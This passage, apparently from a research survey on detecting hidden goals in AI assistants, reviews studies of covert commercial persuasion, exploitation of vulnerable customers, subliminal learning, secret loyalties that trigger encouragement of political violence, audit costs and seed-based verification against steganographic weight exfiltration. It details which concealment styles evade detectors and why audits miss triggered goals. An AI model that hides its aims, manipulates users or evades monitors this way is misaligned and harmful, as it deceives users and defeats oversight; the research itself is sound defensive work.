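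Fine-tuned detectors found exploitative pushes among all replies with an AUROC of 94% to 97%. Separating exploitative pushes from other pushes was harder. The best detector averaged 83% accuracy when it read both the message and the reply, and language models that judged the same pushes without training averaged at most 62%. Counting words worked fairly well for attribution but poorly for exploitation. A reply that comforts an anxious customer uses many of the same words as one that exploits the anxiety. This may also be why the detectors missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of the controls.

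The AUROCs for the two tasks that start from a push differ sharply once the model has to hide its goal:

| Instruction | Exploitation, open-source | Exploitation, closed-source | Attribution, open-source | Attribution, closed-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 88.6% | 91.7% | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| Policy | 88.1% | 92.0% | 95.9% | 93.5% |
| Incentive | 89.0% | 91.3% | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| Covert | 89.4% | 90.1% | 61.2% | 53.3% |

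A monitor can still detect that a covert reply exploits the customer, but a detector trained on overt replies can barely distinguish covert replies that serve a hidden goal from replies that don't.

Exploitation is harder to detect when it relies on a kind of customer disclosure missing from the detector's training data. When Jiang and colleagues left one of the four kinds out of training and tested on it, AUROC was 73.0%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained on the same number of replies covering all four. They suggest that the models' tactics explain the difference. Models mostly offered anxious customers relief, and told customers short of money that the option would save money or was an investment, so a detector that has learned one of these arguments may not recognise the other.

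### The same reply after a different message

Whether a message exploits a customer depends on what the customer said as well as what the assistant wrote. An offer to spread the cost over monthly payments can exploit money worries only in a customer who has them.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues took pushing replies and replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite. The two judging models then labelled the new pairs. In 4,226 pairs, the reply was exploitative after one version of the message but not after the other. A detector given only the reply necessarily scored 50%, because each reply appeared once with each label. Accuracy was 59.1% with the message alone and 96.1% with both.

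For a monitor that sees only the reply, the total variation distance (TV) between the two sides of these pairs is therefore zero, while a monitor that also sees the message can separate them almost perfectly. The disclosure works somewhat like the customer profile that served as a key in the bank example, except that anyone who reads the conversation can see it.

The pairs are artificial, and the judges rated only 14.3% of the swapped conversations and 40.0% of the originals as natural. Accuracy was still 93.7% on the swapped pairs they rated natural. In the ordinary test, reading the message improved the same type of detector by only 3.7 points, probably because most replies repeat enough of the disclosure to reveal it.

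### Why attribution failed on hidden goals

Changing a detector's training data can raise detection well above an AUROC of 53.3%, so that figure isn't a limit on what anyone could detect. When Jiang and colleagues trained a detector on a mix of all four instructions, without using more replies, attribution of covert pushes by the closed-source models rose to 84.3%, even though the training data included no replies from those models. On the open-source models, training on covert replies alone gave 95.5%.

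Under the bound that links AUROC to TV, an AUROC of 53.3% implies a TV of at least 0.03 between pushes with and without a goal, while an AUROC of 84.3% on the same task implies at least 0.44. The two groups of replies were equally far apart in both tests, and only the detector changed. The lower figure was misleading because the detector that produced it had failed to transfer what it learned from overt replies to covert ones.

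Two further instructions to the model for hiding the goal show how this happens. One was to write like a caring friend, and the other was to give only plain facts. The table uses detectors trained on equal numbers of open-source replies, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

| Instruction | Pushes above the no-goal rate | AUROC, trained on overt replies | AUROC, trained on the other three styles | AUROC, trained on the same style |
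|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 40.2 points | 93.8% | 63.9% | 93.8% |
| Caring friend | 27.7 points | 88.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Neutral adviser (covert) | 12.3 points | 59.2% | 81.7% | 95.3% |
| Plain facts | 7.5 points | 48.0% | 79.8% | 99.6% |

The overt-trained detector probably learned to rely on sales language, which a model writing like a caring friend still uses to some extent but a model giving plain facts doesn't. Yet plain-facts pushes were the easiest to attribute when the detector had been trained on them. Training on the other three styles recovered much of the loss, so a monitor doesn't need examples of the exact instruction an operator used. But an operator can try another style, and detectors still scored about 14 points lower on the neutral adviser and 20 points lower on plain facts when those styles were missing from their training.

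The two human annotators did little better than the overt-trained detector. They correctly attributed 56% and 66% of 50 covert pushes, compared with 58% for the detector. With so few examples, all three results are close to what guessing could produce. The annotators also had no training on covert replies.

A detector could achieve the high figures by recognising writing style, because the covert instruction adds a style as well as a goal, and the no-goal assistants had no such style instruction. An honest operator may also tell an assistant to give only plain facts, and the detector might flag that assistant's pushes too. The 95.5% figure shows that the two kinds of reply differ greatly, but not how much of the difference comes from the goal. A no-goal assistant with the same style instruction would be a better baseline.

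Jiang and colleagues studied single replies to invented questions in English, and every goal went against the model's own recommendation. Real support conversations are longer and offer more than two options. The study didn't measure whether customers followed the advice. In the policy condition, some replies repeated the instruction's wording, which made attribution easier.

### Steering without an operator's goal

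Even a perfect exploitation detector can't identify who is responsible for steering a user, because models also steer people without being told to. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran 325,000 experiments in which AI agents with access to users' personal information, such as emails, chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for them. Eight of the 13 agents systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users when the request was the same. Some did so even when the user asked for the cheapest option.

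A monitor who compared such an agent with an idea of neutral advice would find a consistent push towards expensive products, and might blame the airline or the insurer. Reading more conversations would make the pattern clearer without correcting this mistake. Jiang and colleagues avoided it by comparing the agent with the same model without the operator's instruction, but an outside monitor usually lacks the access needed to do this. They suggest that platforms could instead require operators to register their commercial goals.

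### Concealment weakens persuasion

The better a style of writing hid the goal from the overt-trained detector, the less the models pushed. The covert instruction cut the extra pushes from 40.2 points to 12.3, and plain facts cut them to 7.5. An experiment with real users found a similar drop in how much the models influenced people's choices.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chat with one of five leading models. The software had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

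| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. In the open persuasion condition, 22.3% of participants reported any bias, and those who did were usually right about which books the model had promoted.

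Telling the model to conceal its intent cut detection roughly in half, but it also reduced the sponsor's influence on sales by about 20 percentage points. The instruction also changed the wording. Without it, models hedged or warned about the other books far more often than about the sponsored ones, and described them in a few flat phrases. With it, they gave the other books flat descriptions only slightly more often than the sponsored ones, and they tailored their praise to the reader less. Descriptions of sponsored books were still longer, but the average gap fell from 67 words to 29. Salvi and colleagues found that the measured features of the text together accounted for over 90% of the lost influence. Because the models chose their own tactics, this statistical association doesn't prove that each tactic moved readers.

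With the labels, sponsored choices fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### What the choices reveal

Hardly anyone noticed the concealed persuasion, but it raised the share of sponsored choices from 26.8% in the chat with neutral descriptions to 40.7%, a shift of 13.9 percentage points. By the bound on influence, the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of conversation must be at least 0.139. This guarantees only that a monitor who reads one conversation can reach an average error of about 43%, slightly better than the 50% from guessing.

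With about 125 users, the same shift can be detected reliably. If the normal rate of picking a sponsored book is known to be 26.8%, an assistant that only places sponsored books first should lead to about 34 sponsored choices, and one that also persuades should lead to about 51. Flagging any assistant with 42 or more gives an average error of about 5%. Detecting open persuasion would take only about 20 users.

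| Chat | Shift in choices | Users needed for a 5% error | Extra sponsored choices by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion | 34.4 points | about 20 | about 7 |
| Concealed persuasion | 13.9 points | about 125 | about 17 |

Concealment is therefore worthwhile for a sponsor who fears a monitor that counts choices. The assistant sells less per conversation but makes more extra sales in total before the monitor detects it.

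The calculation treats the base rate of 26.8% as exact, but Salvi and colleagues estimated it from 403 people, with a 95% interval of 22.5% to 31.2%. A monitor who allows for a rate as high as 31.2% would need about 275 users. A different catalogue or kind of customer could move the rate much further.

Monitoring also requires knowing which books are sponsored, which in this experiment could be inferred from their position at the front of the display. If an assistant promoted random titles without moving them, an outsider who counted choices would see no title gaining on the others, and detecting the promotion would require the sponsor's list.

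Users' suspicions are a weaker signal than their choices. In the concealed condition, 14.6% of users reported some bias, compared with an estimated 10% or so in the chat with neutral descriptions. The estimate comes from dividing detection accuracy by the accuracy of those who reported bias. The gap in reported bias is therefore about 5 points, while the gap in choices is 13.9.

### Advisers that people rate as helpful

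Other experiments also found large effects and little suspicion. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, had 225 physicians make decisions about neurocritical care cases with an AI's help. When the AI was instructed to steer them towards harmful options, 49% of the targeted decisions were harmful, compared with 2% when it was instructed to steer them towards correct ones. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the hidden goal, because the AI in the comparison group was steering physicians towards the right answer.

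Experts are no better at reporting an AI's influence on their choices when neither option is wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent. For each of several judgment calls, a coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists followed the agent's preference 86% of the time on the analytical decisions, but only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. A monitor would struggle to identify any single recommendation as a departure from the agent's role, because an honest agent could have made the same one.

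*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* tested whether an adviser needs manipulative tactics to steer people toward harmful options. Its 233 participants faced financial or emotional decisions with one good option and three harmful ones. They talked to a neutral adviser, an adviser with a hidden objective, or an adviser with both a hidden objective and a list of established psychological tactics. In emotional decisions, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral adviser, 42.3% with the hidden objective alone, and 41.5% with the tactics added. In financial decisions, both hidden-objective advisers led to roughly twice as many such switches as the neutral one.

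In the financial decisions, no participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive with the neutral adviser, 13.2% did when the adviser had only a hidden objective, and 28.9% did when it also used the tactics. The groups had only about 40 people each, so the figures are rough, but the tactics seem to have raised suspicion without increasing influence. An adviser could therefore hide its goal better with little loss of influence by giving up only conspicuous tactics that weren't working.

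Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), citing the version published that September, reports that the hidden objective raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by about five to eight times. Over three quarters of participants still rated the misaligned advisers helpful. The advisers had participants' personality profiles, so a monitor without them could miss some of the tailoring.

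A larger study supports the finding about tactics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, most of whom talked to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health. One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics. Another had a covert goal but was not told to use those tactics, and its prompt told it not to deceive. In the public policy conversations, the tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than static information cards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions' effects.

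Appeals to fear or guilt may backfire. Beliefs changed less in conversations that contained them, although these correlations can't show causation. The pattern also varied by subject, and in finance the version with manipulative instructions strengthened beliefs more often. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses such tactics doesn't reliably predict how well it persuades. A monitor that counts appeals to fear and guilt would more often catch a model that persuades clumsily, and could miss an equally effective one that uses fewer of them.

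### Advertisements inside answers

Detectors do best when the hidden goal puts something identifiable in the text, such as a product name. *IU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors for advertisements that language models had written into chatbot answers. Given only the answer, the detectors achieved F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00 (F1 combines the share of ads found with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect). The test ads came from the same collection as the training ads.

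In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) changed the ads but kept the products and surrounding answers the same. Newer models wrote the ads in four styles: open and emotional, open and factual, subtle and emotional, and subtle and factual. Subtle, factual ads written by the newer models were the hardest to detect.

| Detector | Ads found, familiar style | Ads found, subtle factual style |
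|---|---|---|
| Random forest (counts words) | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| MiniLM (reads pairs of sentences) | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| BERT (labels each token) | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT (labels each token) | 99.8% | 98.9% |

The simpler detectors failed in much the same way as the attribution detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained on overt replies. They had learned to recognize promotional wording, which is less common in factual ads. The best detector checked for the product, the advertiser and the claims about them, which remain when the tone changes.

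This advantage may not apply to advice. Each ad was added to a finished answer and had to name the product. When an airline's assistant recommends a voucher, the customer has already asked about it, and any honest reply would mention it too. The hidden goal changes which option the assistant favours, so there may be no extra product to find.

A sender can also train a model to evade a detector. Dutta and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write ads that another language model rated as hard to notice. The competition's standard classifier still detected 71% of these ads.

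### When hidden goals are rare

In most of these tests, hidden goals were far more common than they would be in the conversations a monitor checks in practice. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains manipulation that serves a hidden goal, and a detector catches 80% of these conversations but also flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 80 of the 100 manipulative ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 others, so only 1.6% of its flags are correct. A detector can have this problem even with a high AUROC. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 96%.

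Jiang and colleagues ran one test with a more natural mix, in which 9.1% of the replies were exploitative pushes. A detector that read the message and the reply found 67% of them, and 65% of its flags were correct. This implies a false-alarm rate of about 3.6%. If one in 1,000 replies were an exploitative push, about 1.9% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The best ad detector would do much better, because it wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of the answers without ads. If one answer in 1,000 contained a subtle factual ad, about 31% of the detector's flags would be correct. If hidden goals were equally rare, a detector that caught 80% of them could wrongly flag only about one in 1,250 conversations without them for half of its flags to be correct.

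## Evidence from many replies, and goals that rarely act

A detector that is unreliable on single replies can still identify an assistant with a hidden goal, because the same assistant writes many replies and the evidence from them adds up. This works well if the goal leaves a trace in every reply. If the goal acts only in rare situations, a monitor can read tens of thousands of replies without seeing it. (The predicted AUROCs, search costs and token counts below come from no source.)

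### Subliminal learning

The hardest test material for a monitor is text in which nobody can see a trace of the goal. Amram took such text from research on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference for owls by training on number sequences the other generated. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, kept only plain lists of numbers from the *teacher*, the model that preferred owls. The *student*, the model trained on those lists, started as a copy of the same original model as the teacher.

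Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría found in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the effect is real but varies between models. Training one Qwen model on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him from about 0.06% to 78%, but a Ministral model hardly changed.

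Part of the signal is how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's sequences with new ones drawn from the same number frequencies. Students trained on these kept 40% to 92% of the effect, depending on the trait and the model.

### Scoring replies with a base model

Amram's method compares how probable a base model finds each reply under two descriptions of the assistant, such as one that loves owls and one that loves trains. Each description opens a short transcript, followed by the user's question and the reply. The score of a reply x is

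Λ(x) = ln P(x | loves owls) − ln P(x | loves trains).

The monitor adds up the scores of all the replies, and a high total is evidence for owls. This is the Neyman–Pearson test, except that it uses the base model's probabilities because the monitor doesn't have the true ones.

The score separated an owl-loving model from a train-loving one with an AUROC of 62% on a single number sequence, 84% on ten sequences and 96% on 30. GPT-4.1, which read the two candidate prompts and judged the same sequences, reached 68% on 30.

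### Separation grows with the square root

These figures are close to what simple theory predicts. When a monitor adds up n independent scores, the gap between the two averages grows in proportion to n, but the random spread grows only with √n. The separation, measured in standard deviations, therefore grows with √n. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart, then

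AUROC after n replies = Φ(d√n/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 62% on one sequence corresponds to d = 0.43. After 30 sequences the separation is 0.43 × √30 = 2.4 standard deviations, which predicts an AUROC of 95%.

| Comparison | 1 reply | 10 replies, predicted | 10 replies, measured | 30 replies, predicted | 30 replies, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
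| Owls or trains, numbers | 62% | 83% | 84% | 95% | 96% |
| Owls or eagles, numbers | 57% | 71% | 71% | 83% | 84% |
| Owls or no prompt, numbers | 54% | 62% | 61% | 71% | 70% |
| Secret harm or no prompt, text | 62% | 83% | 80% | 95% | 94% |
| Owls or eagles, text | 54% | 62% | 70% | 71% | 82% |

The prediction fits the last row badly, although that row's final measurement has a standard error of 7 points. The prediction also assumes that replies are independent. Amram used a different question for each reply in a batch, but replies in one long conversation share a topic and a user, so each would probably add less evidence.

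An AUROC close to 50% can therefore be misleading. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. Its AUROC was 53%, and they concluded that the two kinds weren't meaningfully separable. But if the three points above chance reflect a real difference, combining the scores of about 480 sequences would raise the AUROC to 95%, and they had generated 30,000.

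Mistakes add up in the same way. When Amram tested whether the two prompted classifiers could tell an owl-loving model's number sequences from those of a model with no prompt, they scored 2% and 21% over 30 sequences. They leaned consistently in the wrong direction, and more data made them more confidently wrong. Without labelled examples, there is no way to tell that a monitor's verdict should be reversed.

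### How much evidence the base model misses

In Amram's most worrying comparison, one model had a secret desire to harm the user and the other had no hidden prompt. Given 30 answers, the base model could tell them apart, but the prompted classifiers couldn't.

The model that wrote the answers does far better when it is used to compute probabilities under the actual prompts than when it is asked to judge the answers. It then reaches 97% on a single answer, more than the base model reaches with 30. By the square-root rule, one answer scored this way provides as much evidence as about 38 scored by the base model. The bound linking AUROC to total variation distance (TV) also implies that the TV between single answers from the two models is at least about 0.75, apart from sampling error. The answers differed this much even though Amram had filtered out every one that a judging model found harmful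 or odd.

The secretly harmful model didn't misbehave more either, although the hidden prompt had changed its wording a great deal. On questions that offered an easy chance to do harm, a judge rated 5.8% of its answers harmful, the same rate as for the model with no prompt.

A monitor doesn't need the assistant's own base model. A base model from the Qwen family reached 82% on answers from a model in the Olmo family. Qwen's chat model reached only 61%, even though it had the exact prompts. Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because they learn from similar text, while later training makes chat models differ.

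### The monitor has to guess the goal

The method compares descriptions of possible goals, so it can't find a goal that nobody has described. It could still narrow down a list of suspected goals. With six candidate prompts, the base model picked the correct one 50% of the time from 10 answers and 56% of the time from 30, compared with 17% for guessing.

A vague description doesn't solve the problem. When Amram described the assistant only as having a hidden intention that it never reveals, the score separated secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones just as well as it had with the specific description. But it flagged the owl-loving model even more strongly, although that model had no instruction to hide anything. The score was mostly detecting the presence of a system prompt. Nearly every company writes one for its assistant, so a monitor using this description could flag the airline's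 honest competitors along with the airline.

The obvious description of a role-compliant agent, a "helpful, harmless and honest" assistant, fails too. Base models rate such an assistant as the most likely author of almost any chat model's text, so Amram had to leave that description out of the six-way comparison.

Other failures show how narrow the signal can be:

- With number sequences, the method couldn't tell a secret wish to harm the user from a secret wish to befriend them (52%).
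- With text, it could no longer tell owls from eagles once the models had instructions not to mention their animal (56%).
- Weaker prompts, such as one that only named the owl as the model's favourite animal, left a weaker signal.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a way to avoid the guessing. They argue that, if the trait came from a prompt, the average surprise of the data under a candidate prompt is a constant plus the relative entropy between the true prompt's output and the candidate's, so it is lowest for the true prompt. Their program therefore searches for a prompt that makes the data least surprising. It first optimises a string of numbers that the model reads in place of a prompt, then has the model put that string into words, keeping the sentences that fit the data best. In 18 of 20 runs, which used the teacher's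 own model and datasets of 10,000 sequences, the recovered prompt named the right animal. The program also worked across different models on real examples of preferred and rejected replies that Hu and colleagues had selected to carry a trait such as sycophancy.

Even with the right description, the score doesn't reliably measure how strong the evidence is. Suppose the scores of 30 answers add up to 10 nats in favour of secret harm over no prompt. If the base model's probabilities were the true ones, the odds would be about 22,000 to 1. Amram's fitted correction for this comparison multiplies the total by 0.19 and subtracts 2.13, which gives −0.23 nats, slightly favouring no hidden prompt. A monitor can estimate the correction by running the audited model under each candidate prompt, but a correction from another model or another pair of prompts can be badly wrong.

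All of these goals came from a system prompt that applied to every reply. A goal trained into the model may leave a different trace, or none until the right situation arises.

### Goals that wait for a trigger

Suppose a goal leaves a trace as faint as the one that separates owls from trains, but only in one reply in 10,000. A monitor who adds up the scores of all replies would need about 2.9 billion of them to reach an AUROC of 95%, compared with 29 if every reply carried the trace. Diluting a faint signal by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the number of replies needed by 10,000 squared. A monitor who knew which situation triggers the goal could score only the relevant replies and would need just 29 of them, which it would find among about 290,000 replies.

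Conditional behaviour can spread through data that contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model to match the teacher's word probabilities on number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names.

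Dubiński and colleagues worry that *secret loyalties* could spread in the same way. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed orientation, deliberately given to a model, towards advancing the interests of a particular actor, called the *principal*. Some loyalties take effect only on a narrow trigger, while others depend on the model continuously judging the situation.

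Lamerton and Roger gave three sizes of a Qwen model a narrow goal. They fine-tuned the models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user had extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. The training data also included near misses, in which the user was moderate or supported someone else, and the models learned to refuse in those cases. A penalty during training kept their replies to ordinary conversations close to the original model's.

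In new conversations that met both conditions, the models acted on the loyalty about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations about the right politician but with no extreme intent, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

The auditors couldn't see inside the models. They used five fixed techniques, such as asking about loyalties directly or writing the start of a confession for the model to finish. Lamerton and Roger checked every apparent success by hand.

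| What the auditor knows | Success rate of each technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus the triggering condition | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, plus the politician's name | 0% to 17% |

Each zero combines 150 attempts per model, so the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. Still, knowing the triggering condition strikingly didn't help. The models ignored extremists who supported the wrong politician, and most techniques involved asking about the loyalty instead of acting out a situation that would trigger it.

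An AI auditor that knew both the condition and the politician did act out such situations, by posing as an angry supporter. It got the three models to show the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its attempts. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of attempts before loyalty training, so even a well-informed auditor needs a model without that training for comparison.

### What a blind search costs

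An auditor who knows neither the politician nor the condition can only try many conversations and hope to trigger the goal. If each conversation reveals it with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Suppose one audit conversation in 10,000 meets the conditions. The models act in 70% of those conversations, so p is 0.00007 and the auditor needs about 43,000 conversations.

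| Conversations that meet the conditions | Needed for a 95% chance of seeing the goal act |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 430 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 43,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4.3 million |

Someone also has to recognize the real cases. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would raise about 43 false alarms in those 43,000 conversations, which would contain three real cases on average. If users met the conditions at the same rate, an assistant with a million conversations a day would act on its loyalty in about 70 of them.

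A goal that acts in 0.007% of conversations can shift average choices by at most 0.007 percentage points. That limit gives little comfort, because the bound on losses multiplies the same share by the worst possible loss. The result is a fraction of a cent to a few cents per customer for a voucher, but it could still be terrible for political violence.

A systematic search requires fewer conversations only if the auditor has a short list of suspected targets and conditions. With 100 politicians, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 100,000 conversations.

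*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient way to study rare behaviour. A program scores how severe each reply is, keeps the prompts that produced the worst ones, tries variations on them, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. The program found prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive replies with as few as 200 evaluations.

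This method requires behaviour that gets gradually worse as the prompts get closer to the trigger. The near misses in Lamerton and Roger's training data largely remove that gradual change. A version trained without them acted in 19% of conversations about the wrong politician, and in 9 out of 17 about one politician who resembled the right one. A search could have used those responses to get closer to the trigger. The mid-sized model trained with near misses acted in none of 100 such conversations.

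### Different from the original, but not necessarily loyal

An auditor could ignore the trigger and check whether ordinary replies differ from those of the original model. Lamerton and Roger measured this difference on real users' everyday conversations and found a relative entropy of 0.0043 nats per token for the mid-sized model.

If many small differences contribute, the summed log-likelihood ratio roughly follows a bell curve with variance 2D and a mean of +D or −D, depending on which hypothesis is true, where D is the total relative entropy. The best test's average error is then about Φ(−√(D/2)), which falls to 5% when D reaches 5.4 nats. At 0.0043 nats per token, that takes about 1,260 tokens, or four to five replies of 300 tokens each. A test could therefore detect the training that installed the loyalty within five replies, even though the loyalty itself might not appear in 43,000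 conversations.

This is a best case, because the test needs both models' probabilities for every token, and an auditor with that much access could compare the models' weights instead. The test would also take longer if the difference came from a few rare words rather than being spread through the text.

More importantly, the size of the difference is weak evidence about the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger also trained versions on mostly ordinary conversation, with only a small share of the data teaching the loyalty.

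| Model | Acts when triggered | Nats per token on ordinary text | Tokens for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (1.5 billion parameters) | 70.0% | 0.0019 | 2,850 |
| Medium (7 billion) | 69.5% | 0.0043 | 1,260 |
| Large (32 billion) | 70.0% | 0.0040 | 1,350 |
| Medium, 12.5% loyalty data | 61.5% | 0.0206 | 260 |
| Medium, 3.125% loyalty data | 55.5% | 0.0239 | 230 |

The two diluted versions differ most from the original model but act on the loyalty least often, so an auditor who ranked these models by their distance from the original would suspect the wrong ones.

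Harmless differences are also common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a test that detects a single step of fine-tuning from the probabilities of one output token. They ran it hourly on 189 commercial model services, for more than four months in total, and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers they contacted replied but wouldn't share details, and two others didn't reply. The test can't distinguish a new model version from new hardware. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), the software that runs a model can change its output even when its weights stay the same.

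*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the published weights. Suppose a third of honest services and all services with a secret loyalty differ from their reference model. Finding a difference then triples the odds that a service has a secret loyalty. If one service in 100 has such a loyalty, the probability rises from 1% to about 3%, the same as after a single voucher recommendation in the airline example.

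To get further, the auditor has to test for the loyalty itself, which requires guessing what it is. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) retrained a small share of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. Models that already had the behaviour picked it up more readily than models without it. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger to use this method, but does need to suspect the right behaviour and have permission to retrain the model.

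## Monitors that see more than the conversation

Few outside monitors get permission to retrain a suspect model. But a platform, a developer or a regulator can often see more than the conversation, such as customer profiles, the operator's instructions, the random numbers behind each reply, the model's internal activity or its training data. Each kind of access removes a different limit on detection. (The figures for picking the best of ten replies, for hidden bits in 300-token replies and for a million training documents come from no source.)

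### Customer profiles and memory

An assistant can use a customer's profile like a secret key, targeting the customer while its replies keep their usual overall distribution. A monitor with the same profiles can check whether replies match them more often than they should. The bound on influence then applies again, with total variation distance (TV) measured on profiles and conversations together. The same holds for anything the assistant remembers from earlier sessions, if the monitor can see it too.

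A monitor that has the profile may still not use it well. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes two cases in which advice scored 5 out of 7 for safety when it was evaluated without the user's circumstances, and 2 or 3 when they were included. But language models acting as judges may not make this correction. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 of them and found that they could learn from new information but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context conflicted with their priors.

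A monitor can avoid this weakness by counting how often replies match profiles, provided it is set to count the right trait. It also needs a baseline, because an honest adviser tailors explanations to the customer too.

### A register of goals

If operators had to register their commercial goals, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, attribution would only require looking up those goals. For example, if the airline had registered the goal of promoting vouchers, nobody would need a detector to trace the push for vouchers back to the airline.

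The lookup works only for goals that operators declare. If an assistant pushes vouchers and the register has no matching entry, the airline may have left the goal out, someone may have trained it into the model, or the model may simply favour vouchers. To tell these apart, the monitor must again compare replies with a baseline. When a goal is registered, the monitor still has to check whether the assistant exploits what customers disclose.

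Existing registers of AI systems are a poor precedent. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a 2025 proposal for a German national register found that existing registers differ greatly in scope and that none works as a comprehensive public register. In one of them, only a quarter of the listed systems were in operation. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) analysed all 409 systems in Canada's federal register and argues that the register's omissions reflect how registers work in general.

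A register could still help customers directly if they see the entry. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy.

| What participants saw | Average shift in attitude (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
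| The label and the chatbot's actual instructions | 6.3 points |

The label added little information, since at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The instructions included the position the chatbot would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no significant effect, so quoting the instructions may work better than labelling the product. But the two studies are hard to compare because one measured political attitudes and the other measured purchases. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that a disclosure depends on what the deployer reports, and they argue that disclosure should be binding and auditable.

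### Recomputing a reply

An auditor can check a declared prompt by running the model again. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) develops a way to do this for a different threat, in which an intruder who controls a company's server smuggles out the model's weights inside ordinary replies.

The method relies on the *seed*, a number from which the software generates all the random numbers it uses to pick tokens. In a common procedure, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token should come next.

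1. A secure log records every prompt, reply and seed.
2. A trusted server draws a secret random sample from the log and runs its own copy of the model over each prompt and reply.
3. At every position, it checks whether the token in the reply is the one the seed should have produced.

The trusted server reads the finished reply in a single pass, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than writing it.

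This check removes the protection that perfectly secure steganography provides. A monitor with the seed can predict the particular reply the model should produce, which leaves hardly any entropy for hiding a message.

Some entropy remains because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on details such as how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a rerun may pick the other one. In the experiments, this left the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions. The hidden information at each position is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the verifier would accept. With two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions, a 300-token reply can hide about six bits, compared with 300 bits if every token carried one.

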